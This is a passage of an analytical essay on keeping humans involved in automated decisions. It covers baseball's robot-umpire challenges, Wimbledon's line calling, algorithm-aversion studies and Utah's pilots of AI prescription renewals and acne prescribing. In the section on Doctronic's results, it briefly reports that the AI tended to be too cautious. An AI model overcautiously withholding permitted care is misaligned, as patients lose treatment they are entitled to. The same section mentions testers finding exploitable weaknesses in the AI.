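Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and 5,686 of them succeeded. The Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports success rates of 59% for catchers, 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers, who have the worst view and rarely challenged.

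The 54% overall rate does not mean that umpires are wrong half the time, because players appeal only when they suspect a mistake. It also depends on how willing they are to gamble. Suppose an overturned call would be worth G to a team, and losing a challenge would cost it C. A player who thinks the umpire is wrong with probability p should appeal if:

pG > (1 − p)C, or p > C ÷ (G + C)

In the first inning, C is high because the team may need the challenge later. By the last inning, an unused challenge is almost worthless, so it makes sense to use it even when it is unlikely to succeed. Data up to June from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) fit this reasoning. Teams that still had both challenges won 60% of their appeals in the first inning but only 36% in the ninth.

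After challenges, an estimated seven wrong calls per game remained, or roughly 17,000 over a season of about 2,430 games, that full automation would have avoided. During the 2025 exhibition games, the 4.1 challenges per game amounted to 2.6% of called pitches, which implies about 158 called pitches per game. Umpires get roughly 94% of them right, so they make about 9.5 errors per game. During the season, there were 4.35 challenges per game, and 5,686 of the 10,557 total succeeded, which corrected about 2.3 errors per game.

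All of these inputs are uncertain, and the umpires' accuracy matters most. The 94% figure comes from UmpScorecards, a website that grades umpires. Before 2026, the site counted a call as wrong only if it was at least 90% sure of the mistake after allowing for possible errors in the tracking data. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* estimates that removing this tolerance and adopting the new official zone lowers measured accuracy by about two percentage points. MLB's figure for the first two weeks of 2026 was 93.5%.

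| Umpires' accuracy | Errors per game | Errors left after 2.3 corrections | Accuracy after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 9.5 | 7.2 | 95.5% |
| 93.5% | 10.3 | 8.0 | 95.0% |
| 92% | 12.6 | 10.3 | 93.5% |

The other inputs make less difference. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* counted 10.9 missed calls per game in 2025 at an accuracy of 92.8%, which implies about 152 called pitches per game instead of 158. Corrections ranged from 2.0 to 2.6 per game between March and June. Players therefore get roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wrong calls corrected.

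The cameras also make errors, with a median of less than 0.2 inches (about 5 mm), according to Eggers. In the first four days of the season, 12 challenges fell within the system's stated margin of error, according to ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026). A few of the "corrections" may therefore have replaced a right call with a wrong one, but nobody could tell because the league treats the measurement as the truth.

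Most of the remaining errors are small. FanGraphs found that umpires misjudged a pitch more than a ball's width from the edge of the zone about once every four games. Nearly all the other mistakes were on pitches that a batter, with the same fraction of a second to judge, might also have misjudged. Teams can get the worst calls corrected as long as they have a challenge left. Mike Trout, one of the game's best-known hitters, says in KTOP-AM's *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy* (2026) that running out of challenges "changes the whole game".

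The format also rewards teams for being good at appeals. By MLB's calculations, the Cincinnati Reds gained 16.8 runs over the season from challenges, and Cleveland lost 13.4. Analysts usually count ten runs as about one win, so the gap between these teams was worth about three wins out of 162 games. Full automation would remove that gap. One could see it as an unfair distortion or as a new skill, depending on what one thinks a baseball game should test.

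The possibility of appeal may make umpires more careful. MLB's accuracy figure of 93.5% was up from 92.7% over the same number of games a year earlier, and Dodgers manager Dave Roberts thinks umpires concentrate harder because they don't want to be embarrassed. But the figure covers only two weeks, and umpires had been improving for years without challenges. FanGraphs notes that their accuracy set a record in almost every season since tracking began.

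### Wimbledon without line judges

Tennis began with the same compromise. From 2007, players on Wimbledon's main courts could challenge a line judge's call, and cameras from Hawk-Eye, the company that also supplies baseball's, settled the matter. In 2025, the tournament replaced its line judges with a system that makes all "out" calls automatically, though a chair umpire still runs each match.

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal of Britain on Wimbledon's Centre Court when Kartal hit a ball clearly out, but the electronic line-calling system made no call. The umpire stopped play and ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and then the game, and complained that officials had stolen the game from her, though she won the match.

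The tournament's organisers found that operators had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of the court. Three balls that needed a call landed there while it was off. The umpire called two of them himself, but nobody had told him the system was down. The organisers apologised and changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking by hand.

This was one failure in a tournament of hundreds of matches, and line judges made many more mistakes than that. But it shows how weak a human backup becomes once the person stops doing the job. The chair umpire had little reason to watch that line closely because the machine normally did. Even after seeing the ball land well out, he ordered a replay instead of awarding the point.

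Baseball's challenge format avoids this problem because umpires stay in practice by calling 158 pitches a game. If the cameras fail, the game continues as it did in 2025. Under full automation, an umpire who had spent weeks repeating the machine's calls from an earpiece would suddenly have to make their own, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. MLB chose the challenge format mainly for other reasons, but it also gains some resilience. That resilience probably doesn't outweigh seven errors a game, because a league could pause play until the cameras worked again.

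Tennis also suggests that baseball's compromise may not last. Savard (2025), in *The MLB’s Automated Ball-Strike System*, calls challenges a transitional step and expects concerns about fairness and legal sports betting to push the league to full automation. Someone who loses a bet because of a wrong call has little reason to value a catcher's skill at making pitches look like strikes. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* also calls full automation inevitable, because viewers who see the machine correct one call will wonder why it doesn't make them all. But full automation would make the catcher's framing skill obsolete, whereas automating line calls in tennis made no player's skill obsolete, because those calls don't depend on how skilfully a player receives the ball.

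### Whether the tradition is more than habit

People who want to keep human umpires for the sake of tradition may have one of two attitudes. Some prefer human umpires because they have never tried anything else, and would stop missing them within a season. Others have tried automatic calls, know the drawbacks of human umpiring and still want it. The second attitude deserves more weight, especially in a game, where the rules exist only because people enjoy playing and watching under them.

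The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but that would defeat the purpose. Inefficiency is therefore not necessarily a defect in a game, although it would be in a cancer clinic. A defender of umpires could say that learning how a particular umpire sees the zone is one of baseball's obstacles. However, Suits meant obstacles that the rules set for the players, and baseball's rules have never required umpires to make mistakes.

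The Triple-A poll is good evidence of a considered preference, because the respondents had played or worked under full automation. They could also give reasons. A.J. Hinch, the Detroit manager, wants to keep the moment when a catcher is frustrated by a close call but unwilling to risk a challenge, a specific feature of the game that full automation would remove.

Other evidence suggests that the preference for human umpires is more a matter of habit. The pitcher Tayler Saucedo said he had always opposed ABS until he experienced it. If a season of challenges can change players' minds, full automation might seem just as natural after ten years. The tradition is also newer than it sounds. People have called balls and strikes since 1869, but the manager Bruce Bochy, who caught from 1978 to 1987, says umpires of an earlier era would never have put up with framing.

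People like the challenge system partly for reasons unrelated to tradition. The Toronto pitcher Dylan Cease calls it entertaining, and MLB promotes each appeal as a moment for fans to enjoy. CBS Sports points out that the league also makes money from it, since a telecoms company sponsors the challenges. If the league had wanted only to preserve the old game, it would have kept the umpires without adding cameras, as 38% of those polled wanted.

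The preference is therefore partly considered but could still change. MLB could learn more by publishing an estimate of how many wrong calls remain and asking players again after several seasons of challenges, with full automation as an option. If their preference stayed the same, that would be a sound reason to accept seven errors a game.

### Experiments on control and appeal

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people were less likely to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a person. The participants seemed to forgive human errors more easily than the algorithm's.

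The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' scores in a maths test, using either a statistical model's forecasts or their own, and earned more for better predictions. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only about a third chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points, about three-quarters did. In a second experiment, almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only two points as when they could adjust them by ten.

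A small loss of accuracy can therefore improve the overall result if it persuades more people to use a good system. Suppose an insurer's handlers judge 80% of claims correctly on their own, its AI judges 95% correctly, and handlers who can adjust the AI's answers get 93% right. If a third of the handlers use an AI they cannot adjust and the rest ignore it, the average is 85%. If three-quarters use the adjustable one and the rest ignore it, the average is about 90%. This argument applies only where people are free to ignore the AI. If the insurer can settle claims without its handlers, the unadjusted AI is still better.

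Baseball differs from these experiments because players appeal an umpire's call to the machine. They accept its ruling as final, so distrust of algorithms cannot be why they want umpires. People sometimes trust algorithms more than each other. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that participants followed advice on numerical estimates more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The players' preference for umpires is better explained by what they enjoy and what they can influence.

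An appeal also gives angry players an alternative to shouting. In 2024, 61.5% of ejections of players, managers and coaches were related to ball and strike calls. Hinch says benches have become much quieter since challenges began.

But the right to appeal doesn't always make decisions more acceptable. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several ways to appeal a social media platform's moderation decisions in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). None made the decisions seem fairer than having no appeal. Many participants objected to the platform's rules or to automation itself, which an appeal about one post could not address. Baseball's appeals may work better because they are instant, everyone can see the result, and both teams already accept the definition of a strike.

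### When the stakes are higher

People seem to want human decision-makers even more when the stakes are moral. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants disliked leaving decisions in medicine, law, driving and war to machines, even when the machine's decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to giving advice showed some promise for reducing this aversion. These attitudes may have changed, because far more people now use AI. If they have not, institutions will face the most pressure to keep a person involved in the decisions where relying on someone less accurate than the machine does the most harm.

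Giving in to that pressure is acceptable in baseball for reasons that often don't apply elsewhere. The players who prefer umpires also suffer from their mistakes, and each team gains from some wrong calls and loses from others. A patient whose cancer a doctor misses gets no benefit from other mistakes to make up for it, and may have had no say in who read the scan. If a hospital keeps a less accurate method because its staff are attached to it, other people suffer from the extra errors. A patient who knows the error rates of both the doctor and the AI and still chooses the doctor is much closer to the players' position.

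Appeals also depend on somebody noticing the error. Catchers see every pitch from about a metre behind the plate, yet they were wrong in about four out of ten appeals. A woman whose cancer is missed on a mammogram has no reason to challenge the result until she has symptoms. Contesting a refused loan is closer to baseball because the applicant knows the result. But MLB limits failed challenges to keep the game moving, and it would be unfair for a bank to do the same, since an applicant who has lost two appeals may still be right about the third.

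## Medical AI that acts without a doctor's approval

A few medical AI systems are allowed to diagnose a patient or issue a prescription before a doctor reviews the case. Their makers and regulators deliberately removed the doctor, mainly because many patients struggle to see one. In the Spanish screening trial, radiologists still read the scans that the AI method would have left unread, but patients of these systems may depend on the AI alone. Instead of a doctor's approval, regulators rely on a narrow task, testing, checks on samples and the company's liability for mistakes.

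### An eye exam without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can usually prevent blindness, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting images of the eye.

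An employee at a family doctor's practice, who needs only a few hours of training, photographs the patient's eyes. The software checks that the pictures are good enough, then gives one of two results. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should be tested again in 12 months. The software doesn't choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases.

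Michael Abràmoff, the eye doctor who founded the company IDx, and his colleagues published the pivotal trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the AI's results with those of an independent centre that used more detailed images. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the AI detected 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). Both rates exceeded the targets set in advance, which were 85% and 82.5%.

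The AI therefore missed about one in eight people with the disease. These misses are easier to accept because retinopathy usually develops slowly and patients are tested again in a year, and a specialist can correct the false alarms. If half of patients skip the specialist's exam, even a perfect specialist finds only 50 of every 100 cases, while an AI that tests everyone during an ordinary visit finds about 87.

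Asking the family doctor to approve each result would add little, since few family doctors are skilled at reading such photographs. Abràmoff therefore concluded that the company should be responsible for the AI's errors, and IDx accepted liability for them and took out malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association similarly took the position that developers of autonomous medical AI must accept liability for system failures and wrong diagnoses. The practice still has to use the camera properly and refer the patient.

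### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to remove the doctor's approval in stages, while patients are already using the AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first such programme for prescriptions in January.

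Doctronic's AI renews medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, lists 192 of them, from hay fever tablets to blood thinners. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
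2. The software looks for a newer prescription in a national database. If it finds one, for example with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician.
3. The AI asks whether the medicine is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor.
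5. The pharmacist sees that an AI issued the renewal and can send it to one of the company's doctors.

Even when no doctor approves the renewal, a pharmacist has to fill the prescription. This is a safeguard against dangerous drug combinations, but a pharmacist normally knows much less about the patient than the prescriber does.

A second company, Legion Health, has a similar agreement for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's AI to hand the case over to a clinician if it detects, for instance, suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

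### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot that goes further, because its AI starts treatments instead of continuing them. Adults in Utah can get creams and gels for acne without seeing a doctor, from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI uses photographs of the face and the patient's answers to choose from a short list of approved treatments.

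According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may not prescribe any tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a doctor at any time.

All three companies move from approval in advance to review afterwards, and then to checking a sample.

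| Company | A doctor approves first | A doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original terms) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | Sample each week |

The doctor is in the loop in the first stage. In the second and third, the doctor reviews prescriptions after the AI has sent them, so the review can lead to a correction but can't prevent a mistake.

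Published accounts of Nolla's schedule differ. The table follows ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which mentions one doctor per prescription in the first stage. According to the state's FAQ, this stage requires two independent doctors, and a company can apply to leave it only after doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and the AI has never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should have blocked the prescription. Later checks would cover at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The state's version is safer because the AI's independence depends on its results, not just on the number of patients.

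### What 100 or 500 cases can prove

If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the AI may still make serious errors. Let p be the share of cases in which it does. The chance that n independent cases contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p that gives this a 5% chance:

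(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%. After 500 it could be about 0.6%, and after Doctronic's first 1,250, about 0.24%. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But 100 cases without a serious error aren't enough to show that an AI is 99% safe.

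The rule assumes that later cases resemble the ones already tested. Doctronic's original terms counted 250 patients in total, regardless of which medicines they took. If only ten of them took blood thinners, a record with no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of about 26% for those medicines (calculated exactly, because the shortcut is too rough for so few cases). Utah has since changed the terms so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office still has to approve each advance. Separate counts make the evidence much more useful, although a rarely prescribed medicine within a group may still go almost untested. Utah also removed two medicines from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

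The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, 500 clean cases are only as much evidence as 250 perfectly checked ones, and the limit doubles to 1.2%. Automation bias makes missed errors likely. Some errors also leave no trace in the file, such as when a patient forgot to mention another medicine. And if the company updates its AI after 400 cases, those cases may be weak evidence about the new version.

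Agreement rates have a similar problem, because they don't separate harmless disagreements from dangerous ones. For Legion's AI, the required rate of agreement with doctors is more than 98% for the first 250 requests, which allows four disagreements, and more than 99% for the next 1,000, which allows nine. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. A doctor who disagrees in four cases out of 100 might prefer a different cream in each, or might have spotted four patients who shouldn't have had the treatment at all. Agreement can also be high because the reviewer approves everything, which a few planted errors would reveal.

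Sampling is better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 100 of them carefully. If a faulty update makes 5% of prescriptions wrong, the sample has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. But if the AI makes a serious error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, the sample will contain one every ten months on average, and patients will have to discover the other nine errors from that period themselves.

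### Why acne is a sensible place to start

An error rate of 3% would be alarming for many treatments, but it is easier to tolerate for acne creams because most mistakes would lead to irritated skin or a few weeks of ineffective treatment, and the patient can see the result and stop. The short list also rules out the worst mistakes. It excludes isotretinoin, so the AI can't prescribe that drug to a pregnant woman even if it badly misreads her answers. Some risk remains, since a patient may not know she is pregnant or may have a rash that only looks like acne.

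The same evidence would be much weaker for a blood thinner. After 250 cases without a serious error, a serious error rate of 12 in every 1,000 renewals is still possible. Such an error could cause a stroke or dangerous bleeding. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such cases. Doctronic's task is narrower than Nolla's in one way, because a clinician has already chosen the medicine, but its list includes drugs that can do far more harm.

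However, refusing a renewal can also be dangerous. A patient who runs out of blood thinners because the doctor has no appointments may have a stroke. According to Doctronic's proposal, 24 of Utah's 29 counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The state therefore needs to compare the AI's patients with similar patients who use the ordinary system, including those whose renewals come late. Measuring how often the AI agrees with a doctor can't provide that comparison.

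### Results so far and doctors' objections

The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives results after about three months, when neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In cases where its AI and a doctor disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the AI, though the office thinks ordinary users are unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

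Slides for the state's medical board, in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, also report that the reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the AI tended to be too cautious. Both findings are encouraging, but the data came from the company, so the state has asked for independent checks. Doctors were also still approving every renewal, so the results can't show what happens without a human in the loop.

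In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. Its main medical argument was that each renewal is a decision, because someone should check whether the dose is still right and the medicine still works. Otherwise, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A doctor who sees a patient about blood pressure tablets may also notice a tremor that the patient hadn't thought to mention.

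The state refused a day later. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that doctors were reviewing every renewal, that the AI asked about side effects and effectiveness, and that patients still had to see a clinician at regular intervals. This answered the call for immediate suspension well, but it was weaker on the later stages, when doctors would no longer review renewals beforehand. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals, so its objection did change how Utah approves them.

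Federal law is a separate problem. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. IDx-DR had to pass a trial against an independent standard before it could work alone, whereas Utah's companies gather much of the comparable evidence during the pilot.

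### A liable company instead of a reviewer

In the eye exam, and partly in Utah, accountability depends on a company having to pay for harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. According to the FAQ, patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and a company must have insurance that covers its AI, or self-insure, before it enrols a patient. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also requires companies to show the state their insurance policy before they sign an agreement.

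The argument for this arrangement is that the company can do more about errors than a reviewer can. A doctor who notices a bad renewal corrects one prescription, but the company can correct the software for everyone. An insurer has reason to charge more for a system that harms more patients, or to demand better tests. The company, the insurer and the state can all learn from sampling how often the AI makes mistakes. The arrangement can also close much of the responsibility gap, because a patient knows whom to hold responsible even if nobody could have predicted the mistake.

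A liable company also has a reason to keep doctors where they are useful. Suppose an AI issues 100,000 renewals a year and seriously harms ten patients, and the company pays each of them $200,000. If doctors who approved every renewal prevented half of these cases, they would save the company $1 million, so it would gain from keeping them if their approval cost less than $10 per renewal. If the AI improved until it harmed only one patient a year, approval would be worth at most $1 per renewal, and the company would probably drop it.

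This works only if harmed patients claim compensation. If one in ten does, the company in the first example saves only $100,000 and has no financial reason to pay more than $1 per renewal. In 1991 Russell Localio and colleagues estimated from New York hospital records that fewer than 2% of patients injured by medical negligence filed a malpractice claim. Patients treated by an AI may find it even harder to recognise an error or prove that it caused their illness. Auditors therefore have to find harm that patients don't sue over. A start-up that insures itself may also have no money left after a serious failure, so the state should check that it could pay claims.

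A doctor's approval can prevent harm that compensation can only address afterward. In Utah, a company in a care pathway pilot like Nolla's must report a critical failure or severe injury within 24 hours, and doctors must then approve every prescription again. This protects later patients if the company still has enough doctors available. The state can also end an agreement at any time, though the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* makes clear that it accepts no responsibility for what the company does.

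Utah relies on doctors as well as the company. Every prescription still carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the FAQ calls the "prescriber of record". In the later stages, most of these prescriptions will go out before that doctor has seen them. Doctronic's agreement protects doctors from disciplinary action by the licensing authority if they only lend their name, but patients keep their legal remedies and could still try to sue the doctor. The doctor could then become a moral crumple zone, blamed for thousands of decisions they never made. Utah could avoid this by naming the company on the prescription as the party responsible for the decision, and naming a doctor only when one has reviewed the case.
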